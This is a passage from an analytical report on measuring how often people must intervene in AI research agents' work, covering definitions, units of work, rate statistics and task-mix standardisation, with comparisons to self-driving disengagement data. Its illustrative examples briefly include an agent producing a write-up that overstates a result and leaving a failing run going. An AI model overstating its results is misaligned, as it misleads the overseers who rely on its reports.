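| 14:00 | Repeats the instruction, and the agent obeys | 1 | 1 | 1 | | |
| 14:45 | Approves deleting old files | 1 | 1 | | | |
| 15:30 | Rewrites a faulty scoring script, then hands back control | 35 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
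| 16:40 | Rejects the write-up because it overstates the result | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| | **Total** | **64** | **12** | **7** | **4** | **1** |

The largest total is twelve times the smallest. In the repairs column, the repeated instruction counts once because both attempts addressed the same problem. Counting the attempts separately would bring that column's total to five.

Total minutes vary much less than the number of interventions. All twelve acts took 64 minutes and the takeover alone took 35, so the broadest definition gives less than twice the time of the narrowest. That stability depends on one long takeover, and counting minutes understates the importance of correcting the unfair comparison. The correction took four minutes, but without it the day's results might have been worthless.

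The choice of definition can also affect the measured change between sessions. If the company stops requiring approvals, the next identical session has nine acts instead of twelve, a fall of 25%, while the other three totals stay the same. If the agent guesses wrongly which dataset is current instead of asking, the researcher has to correct it. The number of acts remains twelve, but repairs rise from four to five.

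OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully involved at least one intervention, but it does not define "intervention". This session would count as involving an intervention under any of the four definitions, while a session containing only an approval would count under just one.

### A definition that a careful reporter could use

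A careful reporter could count an intervention whenever a person tries to correct, redirect, stop, reject or take over an agent's work because of how the agent is doing it. The attempt must come after the agent starts the task and before anyone accepts the result. It counts whether or not the agent complies, and repeated attempts to fix the same problem count as one intervention.

Answers, approvals, volunteered information, changes of goal and rework after merging would each have a separate total. The example session would have four interventions, one of which had to be repeated, alongside two answers, three approvals, one piece of information and one change of goal. Publishing these totals together would show readers whether a fall in interventions came with a rise in questions.

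The reporter would also need a record of each act. The coding scheme in *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a paper on how software engineering students supervise AI, is a good template. It records what in the AI's output prompted the student to step in, the student's reason, the action taken and the means used. A company could add the minutes spent and whether the agent complied.

Labeling the 229,000 prompts in the dataset that Baumann and colleagues collected by hand would take over 3,800 hours at one minute per prompt. Trained people would also disagree on some labels. Two of the researchers sorted 90 prompts into three kinds of pushback or none, and agreed on 80. When they only had to separate pushback from everything else, they agreed on 85. Separating a repair from new information would probably be harder, since the labeler has to judge what the agent should have known.

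A company could have an AI model do most of the labelling, as Baumann and colleagues did. Their model matched the human labels in 67% of cases with four categories and 79% with two. Errors that frequent could hide a modest change in the intervention rate. Switching to a better model could also change the measured rate simply because it labels differently, so the company would have to keep a sample of old sessions and relabel it whenever it changed models.

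## Choosing the unit of work and computing the rate

Once a company has counted its interventions, it has to divide them by the amount of work its agents did. Self-driving companies used miles, which were easy to collect because every car has an odometer. But some miles are much harder than others. A car may drive for an hour on a motorway without meeting a cyclist, then meet five in a mile of San Francisco, so a company could improve its miles per disengagement just by moving its tests to the motorway.

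AI research has no unit of work even as uniform as a mile of driving. A pull request, for example, can fix a typo or rewrite the code that trains a model.

### Seven units compared

The table compares seven units that a company could use. Tokens are the short fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

| Unit | Cost to collect | How it can drift |
|---|---|---|
| Session | Very low in a company's own product | Users hand over bigger or smaller jobs in one session |
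| Task | Moderate, since someone must decide where each task ends | People split tasks or merge them |
| Pull request | Very low | Agents submit smaller or larger changes |
| Agent-hour | Low | Models get faster, or more agents run in parallel |
| Token | Very low, since companies already bill by it | Models reason at greater length |
| Experiment | Low, from the cluster's job records | Agents run many small jobs instead of a few large ones |
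| Human-equivalent hour | High, since someone must estimate it | The estimates change with the estimator and the tasks |

Anthropic reported that interventions by its staff in Claude Code fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025. That fall is hard to interpret without knowing how long the sessions were. If sessions had also become 39% shorter over those months, the agents would have needed as much help per hour as before. Anthropic can't count sessions in software that customers build on its models, because it can't reliably tell which requests belong together.

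Pull requests vary at least as much. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) gives the example of a developer who makes ten pull requests in a day, of which nine are minor documentation updates and one is a critical infrastructure change. It is also unclear when a pull request counts as finished work. In METR's *Research Update*, an agent running an early-2025 model attempted 18 real issues from two open-source projects. METR reviewed 15 of the resulting pull requests by hand and found none ready to merge. Four had passed the projects' tests, but METR estimated that a person would still need 26 minutes on average to fix each one. A company that divided interventions by pull requests submitted would therefore count unfinished work as finished.

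Agent-hours, the hours an agent spends running, depend on the speed of the model. Anthropic has offered a mode in which the same model produces output 2.5 times faster. If all of an agent's work sped up by that much, an agent that needed help every two hours would need it every 48 minutes, even though it did the same work equally well. Running agents in parallel can lower the rate of interventions per agent-hour. If a researcher sets five agents on one problem and keeps the best answer, the agent-hours rise fivefold and the rate may drop to a fifth. People also differ in how many agents they run. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. One averaged more than two main agents at once, while the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52.

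Tokens measure how much text a model processes, not how much work it completes. *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026), by Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, points out that some tokens save engineering hours while others go into useless sessions. If an agent processed twice as many tokens per task but needed the same amount of help, its interventions per token would halve.

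Experiments work well as a unit within one project whose jobs are all similar, such as Safdar and Saadeldin's run of roughly 150 experiments. Experiment counts are a poor way to compare projects, because an agent can do fifty times as many experiments by replacing one large training run with fifty small ones.

Of the seven units, human-equivalent hours take the most effort to collect, but they are the only one meant to measure how much work got done. Any of the other six can change when people or agents organise the same work differently.

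### How shorter tasks can lower the rate

Suppose a company's agents do 1,000 tasks per quarter and need 0.5 interventions per human-equivalent hour, whatever the task. In the second quarter, the company gives them fewer long tasks.

| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour tasks | 800 | 950 |
| Eight-hour tasks | 200 | 50 |
| Human-equivalent hours | 2,400 | 1,350 |
| Interventions | 1,200 | 675 |
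| Interventions per task | 1.2 | 0.675 |
| Interventions per hour | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The rate per task falls by 44%, although the agents need exactly as much supervision per hour of work. The reason is that

$$\text{interventions per task} = \lambda \times \bar{h},$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of interventions per hour and $\bar{h}$ is the average length of a task. In this example, $\bar{h}$ drops from 2.4 hours to 1.35 and $\lambda$ stays the same.

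The rate can fall even if the company's agents keep doing the same work. If staff had split each eight-hour task in the first quarter into eight one-hour tasks, they would have recorded 2,400 tasks and the same 1,200 interventions. The rate per task would have been 0.5 instead of 1.2.

Longer tasks can hide progress in the same way. Suppose the agents improve until they need only 0.25 interventions per hour, and staff respond by giving them tasks that average 4.8 hours. The company is back at 1.2 interventions per task and seems to have made no progress since the first quarter.

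The rate also depends on how tasks are combined. Suppose an agent needs one intervention on a one-hour task and none on an eight-hour task. Dividing total interventions by total hours gives 1/9, or about 0.11 per hour. Averaging the two tasks' rates gives 0.5 per hour, because the short task counts as much as the long one. Dividing the totals is the right way to measure how much supervision a body of work needed.

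Dividing the number of interventions by hours removes the effect of task length only if long tasks need as many interventions per hour as short ones. It also doesn't correct for changes in the kind of work, such as a shift from cleaning data to designing architectures.

### Estimating human-equivalent hours

The most direct way to measure how long a task takes a person is to pay skilled people to do it and time them. METR does this for the tasks behind its time horizons. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the time horizons in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

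Both methods are noisy. In a March analysis, METR (2026) found that 80% of individual timings were within about threefold of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates were within fourfold. The lengths of the longest tasks are mostly estimates. In METR's (2026) January task set, 31 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them.

A company with thousands of finished tasks can't pay people to repeat them all, so it would probably have an AI model estimate the hours. METR tried this on its staff's transcripts. One model summarised each transcript, and another estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the parts that succeeded. Compared with 34 estimates by people, the model's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three, and usually higher.

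Anthropic ran a larger test on 1,000 software tickets for which developers had recorded their time. Claude saw only each ticket's title and description. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the recorded times on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.67 for the developers' own forecasts. Cognition reports 0.74 for the system it tuned to estimate the value of Devin's sessions. These correlations measure how well an estimator can tell long tasks from short ones, not whether its estimates in hours are accurate, so an estimator that doubled every true time would still score 1.

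An error of that kind does not distort the trend. If a company overestimates all its hours by a factor of two, its intervention rate is half what it should be in every quarter, but the percentage change between quarters is still correct. METR's time horizons show the same pattern. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

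Random errors in time estimates tend to inflate the total, because overestimating a one-hour task fourfold adds three hours while underestimating it fourfold removes only 45 minutes. If the errors follow the distribution that METR fitted to its researchers' estimates, the total is about 70% too high. This is tolerable if the total is inflated equally every quarter, but a company that switched from estimating to timing people would see its hours drop and its intervention rate rise.

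Errors that depend on task length are a bigger danger. Anthropic found that Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones. Suppose an estimator with this fault puts the one-hour tasks in the example at 1.5 hours and the eight-hour tasks at 6. The first quarter still comes to 2,400 hours, but the second comes to 1,725 instead of 1,350. The measured rate therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.39, a drop of 22%, even though the agents haven't changed.

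The company also has to decide whose speed defines an hour of work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, uses someone who knows the field but has no background on the particular task. Staff who work on the same code every day would be quicker. *WeirdML Time Horizons* specifies a median AI researcher working without AI, while METR let people use AI on some of its research tasks. Whoever the company chooses should work without AI, or the same task will count as fewer hours every time AI improves.

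Failed tasks complicate the rate because they use supervision without producing work. METR wanted to measure time saved, so it told its estimator to give failed work zero minutes. Under that rule, a task that fails after six interventions adds six to the numerator of the intervention rate and nothing to the denominator. Crediting the full length of the task has the opposite problem, because an agent that gives up on an eight-hour task after ten minutes is credited with eight hours without an intervention. The clearest solution is probably to calculate the rate for completed tasks only, and to publish alongside it the number of failed tasks and the number of interventions in them.

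### From a rate to the chance of an untouched task

An hourly intervention rate is more useful if it can predict how often an agent will finish a task of a given length without intervention. The simplest model assumes that an intervention is equally likely at every moment, regardless of what has happened so far.

Divide a task of length $T$ into $n$ equal slices. If $n$ is large, the chance of an intervention in any one slice is about $\lambda T/n$, so the chance of getting through all of them without one is

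$$\left(1 - \frac{\lambda T}{n}\right)^n \longrightarrow e^{-\lambda T}$$

as the slices get thinner. Setting this equal to one half gives the length of task that an agent finishes untouched half the time:

$$T_{50} = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda} \approx \frac{0.69}{\lambda}$$

At $\lambda = 0.5$ interventions per hour, the agent finishes half of its 1.4-hour tasks without intervention. It finishes 61% of one-hour tasks this way, but only 2% of eight-hour tasks. To finish half of its eight-hour tasks without intervention, it would need a rate of about 0.087 per hour, or one intervention every 11.5 hours. Finishing 90% of them would require a rate of one every 76 hours.

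These predictions depend on how the interventions are spread across tasks as well as on their average rate. Suppose half of the eight-hour tasks need no help and the other half need eight interventions each. The average is still 0.5 per hour, but the agent finishes 50% of the tasks without help instead of the predicted 2%. If a company published the share of tasks finished without help at each length, along with the rate, readers could check how well the model fits.

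### Is the rate constant?

The best evidence comes from research on how often agents fail when they work alone. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's results fit a constant chance of failure for each minute a person would need to do the task. Each agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive isotope, possibly because a long task consists of smaller ones and the agent has to complete them all.

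The constant-rate model predicts that the task length an agent completes 80% of the time is about 0.32 times the length it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI system in that data, the lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough given the noise. The constant-rate model fit human results less well. People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, which implies they would complete about 6% of twelve-hour tasks, but they completed over 20%.

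Later analyses suggested that agents' failure rates fall as a task goes on, and Ord adopted this view in February 2026. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that the evidence for it was much weaker than it looked. A success curve combines tasks of different difficulty, so the average failure rate can fall even if the rate on each task stays constant. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant failure rate of 1 per hour and the other half 0.1. The average rate starts at 0.55 but falls to 0.12 after four hours, because nearly all the surviving runs are on the easier tasks.

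Zhao got around this problem by using repeated attempts at the same task. With a constant failure rate, the chance of succeeding twice at a task of length $T$ is

$$e^{-\lambda T} \times e^{-\lambda T} = e^{-\lambda (2T)},$$

which is also the chance of succeeding once at an equally hard task that is twice as long. This remains true after averaging over easy and hard tasks, provided that long tasks have the same mixture of difficulty per hour as short ones. If double successes are more common than this, the failure rate is rising with length.

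In METR's data, Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. In the older of two data releases, the rate rose for all five of the most capable models when Zhao compared attempts from different batches of runs. In the newer release, it rose for three of the five models that could be tested this way, but the pattern disappeared among the leading models when Zhao used only tasks that people had actually timed. Even a clear rise could have either of two explanations. Errors may compound as an agent works, or longer tasks may be harder for AI than one would expect from the extra time people need.

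The time a task takes a human is an uneven guide to its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI barely increases between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, but rises steadily outside that range. If an agent needed the same number of interventions per task at both lengths, its rate per hour of human time would be fifteen times as high on the two-minute tasks.

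At the other extreme, very long projects may behave like collections of shorter tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) argues that most software projects lasting many months are a series of tasks lasting a few weeks each. In that case, the intervention rate might stop changing once tasks are long enough. But Cotra also suspects that dividing up a six-month project cleanly could itself be a two-month task, and an agent might need a lot of help with it.

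None of this research measured interventions, which differ from failures because the work continues afterwards. People may correct an agent more often near the start of a task, when it has misunderstood what they want, or near the end, when they can inspect a result. They also react late, because an agent's decisive error often comes well before any visible failure. Interventions would therefore tend to cluster late in a task even if errors were spread evenly.

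If the intervention rate varies even modestly with task length, a change in the mix of tasks can create a false trend. Suppose the agents in the example need 0.4 interventions per hour on one-hour tasks and 0.6 on eight-hour tasks. The same change in tasks as before then lowers the overall rate from 0.53 to 0.46 per hour, a 14% drop, even though the agents haven't improved at either length. A careful company would therefore publish separate rates for short and long tasks. The constant-rate model is a reasonable starting point, but using a rate from one-hour tasks to predict performance on week-long ones is little more than a guess.

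### How much work it takes to show a low rate

If interventions are independent, the 95% margin of error on a count of $N$ is roughly $1.96\sqrt{N}$. For the 1,200 interventions in the first quarter, that is about 6% either way.

In practice, interventions cluster. An agent that misunderstands a project may need four corrections on that project and none on the next three. If all 1,200 interventions came in groups of four, they would be about as informative as 300 independent ones, and the margin would double to 11%. Failures also cluster by task. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent's repeated attempts at a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases. Independent attempts would have done so in about 60%.

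METR allows for this by resampling whole families of similar tasks when it calculates its margins of error. A company could do the same with projects by drawing them at random with replacement, recalculating the rate, and repeating both steps a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results would give a realistic range for the rate.

A count of zero needs its own formula. Under the constant-rate model, the chance of seeing no interventions in $n$ hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$, which is below 5% if $\lambda n$ is more than about 3. After $n$ hours without an intervention, one can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below

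$$\lambda_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Showing that agents need fewer than one intervention per 1,000 hours requires 3,000 hours of work without any interventions. If one occurs, the requirement rises to about 4,700 hours. Errors in estimating the hours matter here, even if they are the same every quarter. If an estimator puts every task at twice its real length, 3,000 estimated hours without an intervention are really 1,500, which is only enough to show a rate below one per 500. Clustering weakens the result further, since 3,000 intervention-free hours from two easy projects are little evidence about the rest of the company's work.

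Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, used the same reasoning to ask how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove themselves safe. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If $R$ is the chance of driving one mile without a death and $C$ is the level of confidence, the number of miles required without any deaths is

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}.$$

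For 95% confidence this comes to 275 million miles, or 3 divided by the death rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles at the time, less than half a percent of the total.

That is the best case, in which nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it would take to estimate a death rate to within 20%. This requires about 96 deaths, because $(1.96/0.2)^2 \approx 96$. At the human death rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, and the same fleet would need about 400 years to drive that far.

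The figure of 96 also applies to interventions. At 0.5 interventions per hour, a company would record 96 in 192 hours of work, so it could measure the rate accurately every week. At one intervention per 1,000 hours, it would need 96,000 hours, or roughly 48 years of one person's full-time work. The measure therefore becomes less precise as agents approach full autonomy, which is when forecasters would most want to rely on it.

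AI companies can collect hours much faster than car companies can collect miles, because they can run thousands of agents at once. But their models also change quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At 2,400 hours per quarter, the company in the example would complete about 2,000 hours in that time. Even with no interventions, it could show only that the rate was below 1.5 per 1,000 hours before a new model replaced the one it was measuring.

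## Holding the mix of tasks constant

A company's intervention rate can also change because its agents start doing different work. Self-driving companies had the same problem. Each company chose its cars' operating domain (the roads, places, hours, speeds and weather in which they drove), and its disengagement rate depended on that choice as well as on how well the cars drove.

### Easy roads and hard roads

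Cruise did much of its testing in San Francisco. In a post quoted by Business Insider, its chief executive Kyle Vogt wrote that its cars met challenging situations there up to 46 times as often as in other places companies tested. Vogt had a reason to stress the difficulty of driving there, because Cruise was reporting more disengagements per mile than Waymo. But even a tenth of the 46-fold difference would be larger than the fourfold improvement Waymo reported between 2015 and 2016.

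Suppose a car disengages once every 10,000 miles on freeways and once every 1,000 miles on city streets. If it drives 50,000 miles on each, it has 55 disengagements, or one every 1,800 miles. If the company moves 40,000 of the city miles to the freeway, the same car has 19 disengagements, or one every 5,300 miles.

California's reports didn't let readers correct for this. According to Electronic Design's *California releases report on Waymo autonomous-vehicle disengagements*, Waymo's cars had 112 disengagements on streets and none on interstates or freeways. Companies had to report the type of road for each disengagement but not for each mile, so readers couldn't calculate a rate for each type of road. The zero for freeways could mean that the cars drove very well there or that they rarely drove there. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues at Waymo (2025) later avoided this problem by calculating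 human drivers' crash rates separately for freeways and surface streets in several cities, so that others could compare a driverless fleet with people on the same kind of road.

A self-driving car company that is doing well has a commercial reason to move to harder roads. Full Stack Economics' *This map perfectly explains why Waymo hasn't expanded faster* argues that there was little business in driving people between quiet suburban streets and big shops, since most people there have cars. Waymo therefore expanded from the Phoenix suburbs to downtown Phoenix and the less dense parts of San Francisco. Its disengagement rate in California got worse in 2021, but it was adding cars in San Francisco at the time, so the change is weak evidence that the cars had got worse.

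Testing elsewhere could distort a company's California rate in either direction. An article republished by the law firm Fenwick (2020) gives the reporter Jack Stewart's example of a company that tests its buggiest new software in California, near its headquarters, while running a smooth commercial service in Arizona. Its California figures would look much worse than its service. Another company might practise difficult manoeuvres on a private track until its cars had mastered them, and only then drive in California, so its early failures would never enter the record. Some people in the industry accused competitors of choosing easier miles over time to make it look as if they were progressing.

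### Miles that left the record

Autonomous vehicle test miles in California fell from 9,068,861 in the year to November 2023, a record at the time (California DMV, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles*, 2024), to about 4.5 million a year later. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025) suggests this was probably because Waymo had moved from testing to deployment, where companies did not have to report their miles.

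That seems to explain less than half of the drop. Waymo's test miles fell from over 4.8 million to 2.9 million, according to Cities of the Future's *Waymo Zoox AV Testing*, and this decline makes up about 1.9 million of the 4.6 million miles lost. Cruise had driven 2.6 million test miles in 2023 before the DMV suspended its permits in October, and it never resumed testing in California, according to a post on the Kowatek blog. More of the drop therefore came from Cruise, which had to stop after a serious crash, than from Waymo, whose cars were ready for paying passengers.

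A self-driving car company's cars can appear to get worse when it stops counting its easiest miles as test miles. Suppose its cars drive 800,000 test miles in a familiar district, with one disengagement every 20,000 miles, and 200,000 in a new district, with one every 2,000. Together, that is 140 disengagements, or about one every 7,100 miles. If the company then opens a commercial service in the familiar district and no longer counts those miles, the test record shows one disengagement every 2,000 miles, and the cars seem to need help more than three times as often as before.

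The same thing could happen in AI research. Once an agent can reliably watch training runs overnight, a team might turn the job into a scheduled process that nobody opens as a session. The company's figures would no longer include those hours, which had almost no interventions, so the intervention rate for the remaining work would rise. Chan and colleagues describe a similar gap in staff surveys, where researchers may not report the gains from automating a task because they no longer think of it as part of their job.

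### What people hand to agents

People usually give agents the work they expect to go well. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They tended to delegate work that was self-contained, low-stakes, boring or easy to check. They kept most of the high-level design, along with decisions that required "taste" or knowledge of the organisation. Many handed over harder work as their trust grew. One compared this to using Google Maps only for unfamiliar routes at first, and eventually for the daily commute.

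People mostly give agents work that suits them, so the intervention rate at any given time is lower than it would be across all research tasks. As agents improve, people give them harder work, which can keep the rate from falling and hide real gains.

Both effects may be present in Anthropic's data on its own staff. Between February and August 2025, the average complexity of their Claude Code tasks rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. A typical task at 3.2 was fixing an error in loading a Python module, while one at 3.8 was building a caching system. The share of sessions spent designing or planning code rose from 1.0% to 9.9%. Human turns per session still fell, from 6.2 to 4.1. If harder tasks need more human input, turns would have fallen even further if task difficulty had stayed constant.

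That assumption is plausible, because Anthropic later found that people interrupted Claude Code more often on complex tasks. Anthropic also found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But 8.6% of the tasks in August were small fixes that staff said they would normally have put off. If these needed little supervision, they would have pulled the average down.

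METR (2026) encountered selection bias when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up software developers. METR randomly decided whether developers could use AI on each task they submitted. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. The experiment therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI helped most. Newly recruited developers were 4% faster with AI, with a margin of error that included no effect, and METR thinks the true gain was probably larger. A count of interventions, by contrast, leaves out the tasks that people prefer to do without AI.

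The mix also depends on who uses the agents. After mid-January 2026, Claude Code's longest uninterrupted stretches of work became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggested this was partly because the number of users had doubled and partly because people had returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work tasks. Neither change would mean the agent had become less capable.

### Epoch AI's six phases

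To separate changes in the agents from changes in their work, a company first has to sort the work into types. Economists who study automation often use O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations and the tasks they involve. Its closest match to an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first task listed there amounts to solving problems with computers, which would cover almost everything an AI researcher does.

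Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho of Epoch AI therefore drew up a more detailed list of AI R&D tasks, based on earlier literature and their own brainstorming, and sorted the tasks into six phases. The interventions in this table are invented examples.

| Phase | Work it covers | Example of an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Choosing what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources | Overruling the agent's choice of which experiment to continue |
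| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Pointing out that a planned comparison is unfair |
| Build | Code and datasets | Rewriting a faulty data filter |
| Run | Training and testing models, operating hardware and serving users | Stopping a failing run that the agent had left going |
| Analyse | Interpreting experiments, models, deployments and outside work | Rejecting a conclusion based on one lucky result |
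| Communicate | Sharing findings, feedback, status and decisions | Sending back a summary that overstates a result |

Each phase has subcategories, which contain tasks. "Run", for example, is divided into monitoring runs, keeping the hardware working and keeping models available to users. The three researchers split a task whenever they thought AI might automate its parts at very different times. The same rule is useful for intervention rates, because the rate for a category that combines easy and hard work depends on how much of each it contains.

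They considered organising the list by stage of model building, such as pre-training and post-training. They decided against it because writing code for experiments would have appeared under several stages, and some tasks would not have fitted any.

The list is a first attempt, and its makers asked readers to point out missing tasks. They also warned that AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research. For instance, if agents find another way to share results, they may no longer need to write memos for each other. The hours counted under "communicate" would then fall even though no one had automated memo writing.

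Sorting real work into phases also takes judgement. An agent investigating a crashed training run may read logs, fix code and write up the cause in one session, so someone has to divide its hours between "run", "build" and "communicate". Interventions are even harder to sort. A researcher who rejects a conclusion may be correcting an unfair comparison that the agent designed two days earlier. Counting that intervention under "analyse" would make the agent look better at design than it is. A company could count it under either phase, as long as it always applied the same rule.

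### The standardised rate

Suppose a company's agents do 2,000 human-equivalent hours of work per quarter, split between coding and experiment design. Between the first and second quarters, the agents improve, and staff give them more design work.

| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of coding | 1,600 | 1,400 |
| Hours of experiment design | 400 | 600 |
| Interventions per hour of coding | 0.2 | 0.15 |
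| Interventions per hour of design | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Total interventions | 1,120 | 1,110 |
| Overall interventions per hour | 0.56 | 0.555 |

The intervention rate falls by 25% for both coding and design work, but the overall rate falls by less than 1%. Design work needs ten times as many interventions per hour as coding, so the extra 200 hours of it cancel out nearly all of the improvement.

To remove this effect, the company can calculate what the second quarter's overall rate would have been if the mix of work had stayed the same. This is a standardised rate:

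$$R_{\text{std}} = \sum_k w_k r_k$$

Here $r_k$ is the current intervention rate for work of kind $k$, and $w_k$ is that kind's share of the hours in a reference period. With the first quarter as the reference, the shares are 0.8 for coding and 0.2 for design:

$$R_{\text{std}} = 0.8 \times 0.15 + 0.2 \times 1.5 = 0.42$$

This is 25% below the first quarter's 0.56, which matches the improvement in each kind of work. Demographers use the same method to compare death rates between countries whose populations differ in age.

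A change in the mix can also make agents appear to improve when they haven't. If the agents had stayed the same and staff had given them 1,800 hours of coding and 200 of design, the overall rate would have fallen by 32%, to 0.38, while the standardised rate would have stayed at 0.56.

In the main example, the choice of reference mix doesn't affect the percentage change, because both rates fall by the same proportion. When the rates change by different proportions, the choice can determine whether the standardised rate rises or falls. If the coding rate halves to 0.1 and the design rate rises by 10% to 2.2, the standardised rate falls by 7% with the first quarter's mix but rises by almost 5% with equal amounts of coding and design. A company should therefore choose the mix before it sees the results, and publish the separate rates so that readers can try other mixes.

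Standardising by phase also misses changes within a phase. The agents might have designed variations on experiments that people had already run in the first quarter, then designed new ones from scratch in the second. If the design rate stayed at 2.0, the agents would have improved considerably, but the standardised rate would not reflect the improvement.

Finer categories help until each contains too few interventions. A company that used sixty tasks and four ranges of task length would have 240 combinations. The 1,120 interventions in the first quarter would then average fewer than five per combination, with a margin of error of about 90% on each. Task length still matters, because a shift between short and long tasks can create a false trend, as an earlier example showed. A reasonable compromise would be to publish separate rates for the six phases, each divided into short and long tasks.

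Even then, a small amount of work can determine most of the result. If the agents had done only 20 hours of design in the second quarter, they would have needed about 30 interventions, with a margin of error of 36%. Those 20 hours would still determine more than two thirds of the standardised rate, because the reference mix gives design a fifth of the hours. The company would also have to publish the hours behind each rate.

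SFCTA proposes a similar approach for self-driving cars. A company would start with restrictions on its fleet size, area, hours, speed, roads and weather. It would have to meet standards on measures such as collisions and disengagements over a set number of miles before those restrictions were loosened. Each result would apply to a stated operating domain, so a company could not qualify for downtown San Francisco with miles driven in a suburb. Anthropic could similarly have reported interventions by task complexity. It sorted its internal sessions into four levels of complexity and gave the success rate for the hardest, but published only an overall average for interventions per session.

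### Repeating the same tasks

Another way to hold the mix constant is to give every new model the same set of tasks, with people supervising it as they normally would. If newer models need fewer interventions, a change in the tasks can't be the reason. METR lists fixed tasks as one possible replacement for the experiment in which developers chose their own tasks.

A set of 20 eight-hour tasks would provide 160 human-equivalent hours. At 0.5 interventions per hour, the company would record about 80 interventions, with a margin of error of 22%. At 0.05 per hour, it would record about eight, with a margin of almost 70%. A set this size could detect a halving of today's rate, but would be of little use once interventions became rare.

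Fixed tasks also share the weaknesses of benchmarks. For example, Chan and colleagues point out that the tasks can leak into a model's training data. Inside a company, the leak could be more direct, because an agent that can search the shared codebase may find the solution another agent submitted three months before.

The supervisors learn too. Someone who watched an agent overlook duplicates in a dataset last quarter will probably mention them in the initial instructions this time instead of intervening later. Using new supervisors each quarter would prevent this, but people differ in how readily they intervene. The company could reduce both problems by drawing supervisors at random from a large group and giving them written rules on when to intervene.

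The tasks would also go out of date as research methods changed. If the company replaced them all at once, it would lose its trend line. It could instead replace a quarter of them at a time and have the same model attempt the old and new versions to measure how much harder the new ones were. Statisticians do something similar when they replace products in a price index.

### Work that nobody delegates

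None of these methods can produce a rate for work that people never give to agents, because there are no interventions to count and no agent hours to divide by. Recording the rate as zero would make work done entirely by people look fully autonomous. If the company leaves this work out, its average covers only the work people were willing to delegate.

An intervention rate can omit a large share of the work, because it doesn't count what people do without the AI. In the 2025 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier. By these estimates, an intervention rate would have left out 72% of their work in 2024 and 41% in 2025. If the newly delegated work was harder, even an unchanged rate would have indicated considerable progress.

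The company should therefore publish the intervention rate together with the share of work that agents never touched. A rate of 0.42 means much more if people kept 10% of the work for themselves than if they kept 60%. The survey also asked staff how much of their work they could "fully delegate", and more than half answered between 0% and 20%. The share that can be fully delegated is a different quantity, because it excludes work that people delegate and then supervise closely.

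Measuring the undelegated share requires a record of what people do as well as what agents do. Chan and colleagues suggest software that sorts the activity on a researcher's screen into categories such as designing experiments, writing code, directing AI and reviewing its output. Researchers may object to being watched this closely. The software would also miss thinking done away from the screen. That probably includes much of people's choosing and designing, so the software would tend to undercount the work they are least likely to delegate.

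A large share of undelegated work doesn't prove that agents can't do it. Some of Anthropic's engineers kept tasks because they enjoyed them, or because explaining the task would take longer than doing it. One engineer usually didn't bother to use Claude for tasks that would take less than ten minutes.

The company could give agents a random sample of some kinds of undelegated tasks, but it would be reckless to do this with decisions such as which model to train next. For those decisions, the agent could make a recommendation while a researcher decided independently, and the company could record how often they disagreed. It could count these disagreements in place of interventions, although the researcher might have accepted some of the agent's choices if they had seen them first.

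The undelegated share can also fall even if people hand over none of their existing work. Anthropic's staff estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened without it, including extra documentation and interactive charts. Suppose a team does 40 hours of work and delegates half of it. If its agents then add 20 hours of charts that nobody would otherwise have made, the undelegated share drops from 50% to 33%, though people still do the same 20 hours themselves. To avoid this, the company could also report how many of the tasks on Epoch AI's list agents did not work on at all. That count might already exclude high-level planning, which OpenAI found made up a minimal but non-zero share of its agents' output.

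## Finding the interventions that the count misses

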